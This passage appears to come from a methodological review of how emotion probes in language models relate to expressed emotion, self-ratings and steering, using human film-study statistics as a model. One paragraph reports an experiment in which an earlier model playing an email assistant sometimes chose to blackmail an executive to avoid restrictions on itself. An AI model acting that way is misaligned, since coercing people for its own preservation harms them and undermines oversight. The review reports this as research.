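Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether readings just before a reply predict readings during it. They used eight messages in which the user's emotion differed from the one a suitable reply would express, such as a cheerful plan to drive all night without sleep. They sampled twenty tokens of each reply and averaged the probe scores across them. These averages correlated .87 with the scores at the colon after "Assistant" and .59 with the scores at the punctuation mark that ended the user's message.

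The .87 correlation is between readings of the same probe at different positions, so it is closer to an autocorrelation than to coherence between two components. It is also computed across different prompts and emotions, so if some emotions generally score higher than others on the assistant's tokens, that alone will raise it. "Loving" scores, for example, rose at the colon for all eight messages. The result supports the idea that the model prepares an emotional tone before the first word, but eight messages are a small sample.

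The scores at the end of the user's message correlated only .11 with those at the colon, so the model was not simply carrying the user's emotion forward. This .11 is hard to reconcile with the other two correlations, because if all three came from exactly the same scores, the two earlier readings together would have to predict the readings during the reply almost perfectly. They probably come from somewhat different sets of scores, so it would be unwise to combine them in a further calculation.

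Another experiment compared the readings with behaviour in an earlier version of the model, which played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid restrictions on itself. The researchers wrote six versions of the scenario and sampled fifty responses to each. Versions with higher "desperate" scores at the colon tended to produce more blackmail. This correlation is across six prompts, so it cannot show why the model chose blackmail in one response to a prompt and not in another response to the same prompt.

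### Present speakers, other speakers and lasting states

In a conversation, the model has to keep track of at least two speakers' emotions. To separate them, Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues in which the human and the AI assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion, such as an excited human with a melancholy assistant. They then computed four sets of directions, one for each combination of whose emotion was represented and whose turn it was.

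The direction for the assistant's emotion during its own turns was very similar to the direction for the human's emotion during the human's turns. The two directions for the other speaker's emotion were also similar. However, the present speaker's directions were nearly at right angles to the other speaker's, so a score on one is of little use for predicting a score on the other. Replacing the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave much the same directions. The model apparently has one set of directions for the present speaker and another for the other speaker, with no special set for the assistant.

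The story directions resemble those for the current speaker, so a "sad" score from the story direction is mostly about the user during the user's message and about the assistant during the reply. Running one cross-correlation across both would mix readings about two different speakers.

The researchers also looked for a lasting state, present at every token even when the emotion was irrelevant to the words. They generated dialogues that began by describing a character's emotion, then had the character express it, hide it or talk about something else. A classifier trained on these dialogues chose among 15 emotions, so chance accuracy was 6.7%. Its accuracy was 76% for hidden emotions and 39% when the character discussed a neutral topic.

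These results need not reflect a lasting emotion, because the model could have used attention to recall the description at the start of the text at any point. The classifier also did badly on ordinary documents, where its scores were low overall and highest on passages with little discernible emotion. The researchers suspect that it had learned peculiarities of the training dialogues.

They conclude that their emotion directions are "locally scoped", meaning that each tracks the emotion most relevant to the current or upcoming words. A steady tone over a whole conversation might then come from the model activating similar concepts repeatedly, perhaps by attending to earlier text. They don't rule out a lasting state that their methods missed, which might not correspond to a single direction or might exist only in the stored information that attention uses.

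### What local emotions imply for the subject

Anna's heart rate is her own throughout the film, even when a character on screen is terrified, but a probe score doesn't always track the same individual's emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues explain in a summary of their work that when Claude writes a story, the scores temporarily track the character's emotions and may return to Claude's at the end.

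Sometimes the score does not match any feeling that someone has expressed. In one version of the painkiller message, the user feels great after taking a dangerous dose, but the "terrified" score rises during the user's words, apparently because the situation is alarming.

If the trained model is the subject, a correlation can still include all of these positions. It then measures whether the emotion concept active in the model matches the emotion in the text, regardless of whose emotion it is. A high correlation during a story about a grieving widow would show that the model represents grief while writing about it, but not whether the assistant is grieving.

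To treat the assistant character as the subject, the researcher would have to keep only the passages in which the assistant reacts to something, and leave out quotations, fiction and descriptions of the user's feelings. Someone should mark these passages without seeing the probe scores. Even then, a smooth series of scores would not show that the assistant has one continuing emotion, because repeated recall of the same earlier text could make the scores smooth too.

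### How to run a token-level analysis

A limited search found no study that cross-correlated a token-by-token probe series with a series of expressed emotion from the same text. The closest, *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), compares the activations at each generated token with the direction for a target emotion and rescales positions so that short and long replies line up. The paper has an unfilled placeholder where the observed pattern should be, so there is no result to compare. The analysis also lacks a separate score for the emotion in the text. Rescaling would make lags hard to interpret, because one-tenth of a reply might be five tokens or fifty.

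A feasible study could adapt the film procedure as follows.

1. Write forty prompts that call for changes of emotion within a reply without asking for any particular emotion. For example, a user might have won a scholarship and lost a grandparent in the same week. Sample ten replies of about 400 tokens to each prompt and save the tokens.
2. Choose the emotion direction and layer using other texts. Then run the model over each saved reply, record the probe score at every position and subtract the usual score for each common token.
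3. Split each reply into sentences, which would give about twenty, and average the probe scores within each sentence.
4. Have a different model score the emotion in each sentence. It can see earlier sentences to work out what "it" or "she" refers to, but not later ones. Score some sentences on their own as well, to check whether the earlier text is making the scores run late.
5. Correlate the two series at lags from −2 to +2 sentences and report all five correlations instead of searching for the largest.
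6. Average the correlations over the ten replies to each prompt, then over the forty prompts, so that the margin of error reflects forty situations and not 400 replies.

Only the averages across replies would be worth interpreting. If neighbouring sentences correlate .5 on both measures, a single reply of twenty sentences has an effective sample size of about 12.

Averaging over sentences also leaves the correlation at lag 0 ambiguous, since the average includes positions both before and after the sentence's most emotional word. The full stops offer a cleaner comparison. At a full stop, the model has processed all of the sentence just finished and none of the next, and the token is always the same. Let sᵢ now be the probe score at the full stop after sentence i, and let eᵢ be the judge's score for that sentence. The researcher can then fit

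eᵢ₊₁ = a + b eᵢ + c sᵢ + error

A positive c means that the probe score helps predict the next sentence's emotion even after accounting for the judge's score for the last sentence. The extra information still comes from the text, which may contain something the judge's score left out, such as a sad fact from three sentences earlier.

To test whether the direction affects the next sentence, the researcher could cut each reply off at the end of a sentence and sample the next one with and without steering. The steering should be weak enough to keep the probe score within its normal range, since strong steering could change the text in ways that ordinary variation does not.

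## Control comparisons: the shared stimulus, the wrong emotion and measurement error

A token-level study like the one outlined above might find a correlation of .22 between probe scores and expressed emotion. Even if the correlation is statistically significant, interpreting it requires further comparisons. The prompt may have produced the correlation by affecting both measures. The probe may respond to any pleasant text, not specifically to happiness. Or the two may be closely related, but measurement error may have made the correlation much weaker.

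### One person's feelings and another person's heart

Mauss and colleagues discuss how to judge a correlation of .22 between two of a person's emotional responses. A researcher can test it against zero or call it medium-sized by the usual conventions. In a more stringent random-pair control, the researcher correlates Anna's feelings with Ben's heart rate during the same film, repeats this for many random pairs of viewers, and checks whether signals from the same person correlate more closely. A film that frightens everyone at the same moment will make Anna's fear and Ben's heart rate rise together even though only the film connects them, and surrogate series can't test for this shared effect.

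Golland, Arzouan and Levit-Binnun (2015), in *The Mere Co-Presence*, used random pairs to separate the effect of a film from the effect of watching it with other people. They recruited 26 groups of three women who knew one another, seated each group on a couch and asked them not to talk. The groups watched excerpts from a comedy and a horror film, each a little over seven minutes long. The researchers recorded heart rate and skin conductance from two women in each group. For each signal, they correlated the two women's recordings and took the highest correlation at any lag up to ten seconds. They then did the same for random pairs of women who had watched the same excerpt in different groups.

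| Signal and film | Watched together | Watched in different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance, comedy | .49 | .36 |
| Skin conductance, horror film | .44 | .26 |
| Heart rate, comedy | .14 | .10 |
| Heart rate, horror film | .19 | .14 |

Both columns involve the same search over lags, so the search doesn't easily explain the difference between them. Golland and colleagues attribute the difference to the women sitting on the same couch, but the women were also acquaintances, who may share a sense of humour, and they heard the same noises from the corridor. A random-pair control removes only the influences that the two members of a random pair also share.

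These correlations compare the same signal in two people, not two components in one person. They can't serve as benchmarks for coherence, but they show how far a film can synchronise people who have no contact with each other. If Anna's feelings correlated .36 with her own skin conductance, we would also want to know how well her feelings correlated with Ben's skin conductance.

The random-pair control can also make real coherence look weak. Suppose a joke amuses every viewer at the same moment, and amusement makes each of them laugh. Anna's amusement will then match Ben's laughter almost as well as it matches her own laughter. If a researcher finds no difference between true and random pairs, the film could account for the correlation, but feelings and laughter may still be connected.

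### One completion's rating and another's probe score

With a language model, the equivalent control pairs the rating from one sampled completion with the probe score from another completion of the same prompt. The completions share the prompt and weights but not the sampled words.

To see what the swap does, recall that a covariance splits into a part between prompts and a part within them. Suppose the covariance between prompts is 3.6, the covariance within prompts is 0.5, and both components have a total variance of 5. For true pairs, the correlation is

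(3.6 + 0.5)/5 = .82

Swapping removes the covariance within prompts, because the words sampled in one completion have no effect on another. For swapped pairs, the correlation is

3.6/5 = .72

Most of the .82 therefore comes from the choice of prompts. The difference of .10 understates how strongly the two measures are related across completions of the same prompt. If 4 of the 5 units of variance lie between prompts, only 1 lies within them, and the correlation within prompts is 0.5/1 = .5. A researcher who reports true and swapped correlations should therefore also report the correlation over samples of the same prompt.

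The simplest way to swap is to pair each completion's rating with the probe score of the next completion in the list. Random shuffling sometimes pairs a rating with its own completion's score, which matters little with 25 completions per prompt but a lot with two. For a significance test, the researcher can shuffle the ratings within each prompt a thousand times and count how often the correlation reaches .82. The probe reading has to come after the first sampled word, or swapping would change nothing.

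Even if ratings and probe scores agree more closely in true pairs than in swapped pairs, the model may be basing its rating on the emotional tone of its own reply. Researchers can check this by giving it replies that a different model wrote to the same prompts, then taking the same ratings and probe scores. If the advantage of true pairs is just as large, it doesn't depend on the model having written the text.

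Martorell and Bianchi generated only one conversation per topic with each model, so their data contain no second conversation to swap in. They made a similar comparison by pairing the emotion rating at each turn with a probe score read after a different question, about the length of the previous reply. Although the conversation, turn and answer format were the same, the association fell from .33 to .07 for wellbeing, from .27 to .03 for interest, from .09 to .03 for focus and from .09 to .01 for impulsivity. Sharing a conversation and an answer format therefore accounts for little of the association found when the probe is read after the emotion question. The comparison can't rule out that the probe is picking up the number the model is about to write, because that number also changes when the question is about length.

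### Happiness ratings and the interest probe

A happiness rating could correlate with the happiness probe just because both depend on how pleasant the conversation is. In that case, the rating should also correlate with an interest probe, since interesting conversations are often pleasant.

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix to check for problems like this. A researcher measures several traits, each by several methods, and puts all the correlations in one table. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate, and more strongly than measures of different traits do, even when the different traits share a method. Happiness ratings should therefore correlate more strongly with happiness probe scores than with interest probe scores or interest ratings.

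Martorell and Bianchi have the data for such a matrix, with four states and two methods. After the question, the rating was most strongly associated with its own probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations of model and state. With four probes, we would expect 8 by chance. In 10 combinations, the rating's association with its own probe was the weakest of the four. In LLaMA 8B, for instance, the happiness rating's association was .77 with the interest probe and .10 with the happiness probe.

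A more sensitive comparison did show slight specificity. On average, a rating's association with its own probe was 0.08 lower than its association with the strongest of the other three. Some shortfall is expected when one value is compared with the highest of three, and randomly relabelling the probes gave a shortfall of 0.15. The difference between 0.08 and 0.15 is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .013). Specificity was clearest for wellbeing, where the rating was most strongly associated with its own probe in five of the eight models.

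The ratings also correlated with one another in ways that the probe scores did not.

| Pair of states | Between ratings | Between probe scores before the question | Between probe scores after the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing and interest | .34 | .52 | .28 |
| Wellbeing and focus | .42 | −.05 | .16 |
| Interest and focus | .44 | −.02 | .24 |
| Wellbeing and impulsivity | .10 | −.25 | −.26 |
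| Interest and impulsivity | .11 | −.53 | −.17 |
| Focus and impulsivity | −.03 | −.27 | −.14 |

The happiness rating correlated at .42 with the focus rating but had an association of only .33 with its own probe. The two statistics are calculated slightly differently, but this is the pattern Campbell and Fiske's method is designed to detect, in which a shared method produces a stronger correlation than a shared trait.

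One possible reason is that the models may be giving more or less favourable descriptions of themselves, since happiness, interest and focus are desirable in an assistant and impulsivity isn't. LLaMA 8B fits this explanation quite well, as its impulsivity rating correlated at −.46 with focus and −.24 with happiness. Some contexts could also make a model favour high numbers whatever the question, but that should raise the impulsivity ratings as well, and they are barely related to the others.

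Poor probes are a less convincing explanation. In 23 of the 32 combinations, a probe's score at the token that opens the reply correlated more strongly with its own average over that reply than with any of the other three probes' averages. This test is easier than the one the ratings failed, because both readings use the same method, but four probes that all measured the same thing would not pass it. Similarity between probes also explained little of how strongly a rating was associated with the wrong probe. Even the correlation between two probes' scores accounted for only about 11% of the variation.

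Ratings of different states were less correlated with each other in larger models. The average correlation fell by .18 for each doubling in model size in the LLaMA family and by .07 in the Gemma family. However, the ratings' specificity to their own probes showed no clear change in LLaMA and fell slightly in Gemma.

### Whose happiness?

Another possible error is that the model rates the wrong subject, such as the user, instead of itself. Martorell and Bianchi asked the models separately how happy the user and "the assistant" seemed. If the ordinary self-rating describes the model's own state, it should be much closer to the rating of the assistant than to the rating of the user.

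| State | Association with the rating of the assistant | Association with the rating of the user |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | .39 | .27 |
| Interest | .44 | .37 |
| Focus | .31 | .38 |
| Impulsivity | .31 | .27 |

For three of the states, the rating of "you" was slightly closer to the rating of the assistant than to the rating of the user. For focus, it was closer to the rating of the user. Some association with the user's state is expected, because two people in a pleasant conversation may both be enjoying it. The low values in the middle column are more surprising. If the model processes "you" and "the assistant" as the same subject, then two questions about that subject at the same point in the conversation produced ratings that agreed only moderately.

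The gap between assistant and user widened with model size, by .08 per doubling in LLaMA and .05 in Gemma. Ratings from much larger models may therefore distinguish the two better, but this extrapolates from seven models with 27 billion parameters or fewer.

### Emotional and neutral material

To test whether coherence is related to emotion, a researcher can compare emotional material with neutral material. In some human studies, heart rate and feeling appeared about as coherent during neutral films as during emotional ones. Mauss and colleagues doubt that a completely neutral state is possible, since a dull film is unpleasant and an interesting one is pleasant. They suggest comparing more emotional states with less emotional ones. They also recommend comparisons with hunger, tiredness and mental effort. For example, someone doing difficult sums may frown, sweat and feel tense at the same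 time.

For a language model, the less emotional material might be requests to sort a list or explain a tax form. Martorell and Bianchi report one such comparison, in which they correlated the first-turn ratings with the probe scores at the token that opened the first reply. The average correlation was .27 for the 40 topics they wrote to bring out particular states and .13 for the 60 everyday topics.

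This doesn't necessarily mean that emotion strengthens the connection, because the emotional topics were also meant to cover a wider range of states. If the slope and noise were the same in both groups, a spread of probe scores about twice as wide in the emotional topics would be enough to explain the whole difference. Comparing the slopes would show whether anything else had changed.

A researcher can also include a question with a known answer, such as asking the model to rate the length of its replies from 0 to 9, and compare the ratings with the word counts. If longer replies don't get higher ratings, the model may be bad at using the scale, and its happiness ratings would then be weak evidence about whether it has access to its own states.

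### Correcting for noise

The controls so far guard against correlations that are misleadingly high, but noise can also make a correlation misleadingly low. A measure's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from real differences in what it measures, with the rest being random error. Let rₓᵧ be the observed correlation, and rₓₓ and rᵧᵧ the reliabilities of the two measures. The correlation we would expect from error-free measures is

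r_true = rₓᵧ / √(rₓₓ × rᵧᵧ)

Statisticians call this correction disattenuation. In the 2005 film study, the average correlation between felt amusement and facial behaviour was .73. If the two measures had reliabilities of .80 and .84, the corrected correlation would be

.73 / √(.80 × .84) = .73/.82 = .89

On that assumption, feelings and faces were even more closely related than the reported correlation suggests. But the correction depends heavily on the reliabilities. Values of .6 and .7 would give a corrected correlation of 1.13, which is impossible. A result above 1 means that the reliabilities used are too low, that the errors in the two measures are correlated, or that the observed correlation is high by chance.

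The reliabilities also have to match the design. A questionnaire can reliably distinguish cheerful people from gloomy ones and still be poor at detecting changes in one person's mood over five minutes. For a correlation within each viewer, the researcher needs to know how reliably the dial measures changes within a viewer.

We can use this formula to check whether noise explains the weak association between wellbeing ratings and probe scores before the question. If we treat the .11 as an ordinary correlation, a true correlation of .5 would require the two reliabilities to multiply to about .05. Martorell and Bianchi found that the wellbeing score at the token that opens a reply had a median correlation of .45 with the average over the reply. If we take .45 as a rough estimate of the probe's reliability, the rating's reliability would have to be about .11. That is possible, but it would make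 the rating almost useless on its own.

Disattenuation assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. A probe score taken at the token that produces the rating breaks this assumption, because anything that disturbs the activations there may affect both the score and the rating. Correcting the association of .33 measured after the question would then inflate an estimate that may already be too high.

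In the swapped-completion example, differences between prompts accounted for 4 of the 5 units of variance, so a single completion measures its prompt's average with a reliability of .8. Dividing the swapped correlation of .72 by .8 gives .90, the true correlation between prompts (3.6/4). Dividing the .82 for true pairs by .8 gives 1.03, because a completion's rating and probe score tend to deviate from their prompt averages in the same direction.

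### Why identical answers don't show reliability

If Anna watches a film twice and gives it the same rating both times, the agreement is informative because she may have been more tired the second time or read the scale differently. When a researcher gives a model the same text twice, nothing has changed, so the probe score and the probability-weighted rating are each bound to be the same both times. This agreement is uninformative, since even a model that answered 5 to everything would produce it.

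To estimate reliability, the researcher has to vary something that shouldn't affect the answer. For a happiness rating, the obvious choice is the wording. One version could ask "how happy are you right now" and another "how good is your mood at the moment". A third could reverse the scale, so that 0 means very happy, which would expose a tendency to favour high numbers. Asking how happy the user is, or how happy the model was earlier, would be a different question, so a different answer would not show that the rating is unreliable.

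Martorell and Bianchi used one wording for each state, so we don't know how reliable their ratings are. Two studies they cite give reason for concern. Tagliabue and Dung (2025) found that models' answers to a wellbeing scale changed when the questions were reworded but kept their meaning, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024) found that models' survey answers depended on the order and labelling of the options.

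Averaging over several wordings helps. If answers to any two wordings have a correlation of r across conversations, the reliability of the average of k wordings is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With a correlation of .5, three wordings give 1.5/2, or .75. Each wording needs its own branch.

Split halves work better for a probe. The researcher can divide the training texts into two sets, build a happiness direction from each, and correlate their scores on new replies. Alternatively, the researcher can score the odd-numbered and even-numbered sentences of each reply separately and correlate those scores. In both cases, the formula with k = 2 estimates the reliability of the full measure. High agreement doesn't prove that the probe measures happiness, because two directions that both responded to exclamation marks would also agree.

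Sampling the answer also adds noise, and we can estimate how much. Martorell and Bianchi scored the same 32,000 answers both as probability-weighted averages and as sampled digits. For wellbeing, the weighted rating correlated at .44 with the probe score after the question, while the sampled digit correlated at .31. If sampling noise explains the whole difference, the sampled digit is only (.31/.44)², or about half, as reliable as the weighted rating. The most probable digit correlated at .35, probably because it treats a 6 that was nearly certain the same as a 6 that was barely more probable than a 7.

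### Steering as a check

Steering changes the supposed cause, while swapping, relabelling and disattenuation only help to interpret a correlation. Martorell and Bianchi added each state's direction to the activations, or subtracted it, while the model processed an unchanged conversation and answered the rating question. The rating moved significantly in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. It moved the wrong way in two and did not change significantly in the other five. Going from subtraction to addition raised the happiness rating by 2.1 points on average and the other three ratings by 0.9 to 1.0.

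The words in the conversation stayed the same, so a difference in the text can't explain these changes. Steering adds evidence that the direction, or something it affects, helps to determine the rating. Without the steering results, the probe score and the rating could be separate effects of the same words.

Steering needs controls too, because any large disturbance might change a rating. In the two smallest LLaMA models, the researchers steered along 20 random directions of the same length as the probe direction. The probe direction had a larger effect than all 20 in only 4 of 8 cases. In LLaMA 3B, for example, steering with the focus direction moved the focus rating by 2.77 points, and no random direction moved it by more than 0.70. But steering with the happiness direction moved the happiness rating by only 0.41 points, while one random direction moved it by 0.85. In LLaMA 1B, random directions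 moved some ratings by almost 4 points. The count of 25 out of 32 comes from comparing each effect with zero, so it would probably be lower if the probe direction had to have a larger effect than random directions in every model.

We also don't know whether the effects are specific to each state, because the researchers steered each rating only with its own direction. A fuller test would also steer the happiness rating with the interest, focus and impulsivity directions. The ratings were often associated with the probes for other states, so the directions for those states might shift them just as much.

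Even a specific effect would not show that one shared state causes both the rating and the emotion in the text. In the earlier experiment, a judge could usually tell which replies had been steered towards happiness, so the same direction can influence both. But it could do so by separate routes, for example by making high digits more likely when the model gives a rating and warm phrases more likely when it writes a reply. The effect also depends on when the steering is applied. In LLaMA 3B, steering only the previous reply moved that reply's probe scores by 9 to 16 standard deviations but barely changed the rating, while steering from the question onwards had 68% to 104% of the full effect.

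Steering can show that a is not zero in the equation E = aL + u, but the correlation between L and E also depends on how much L varies without steering and how much of the rating comes from u. A direction could therefore move the rating by two points under strong steering and still account for almost none of the rating's variation in ordinary conversations.

Researchers could test this more directly by holding the happiness score at its average value while the model reads its completion and answers the rating question. They would then correlate the ratings with a judge's scores for the text, using both true and swapped pairs. If true pairs no longer showed a stronger correlation than swapped pairs, the connection between a completion and its rating would have depended on the happiness direction. If they still did, something else must also connect the two.
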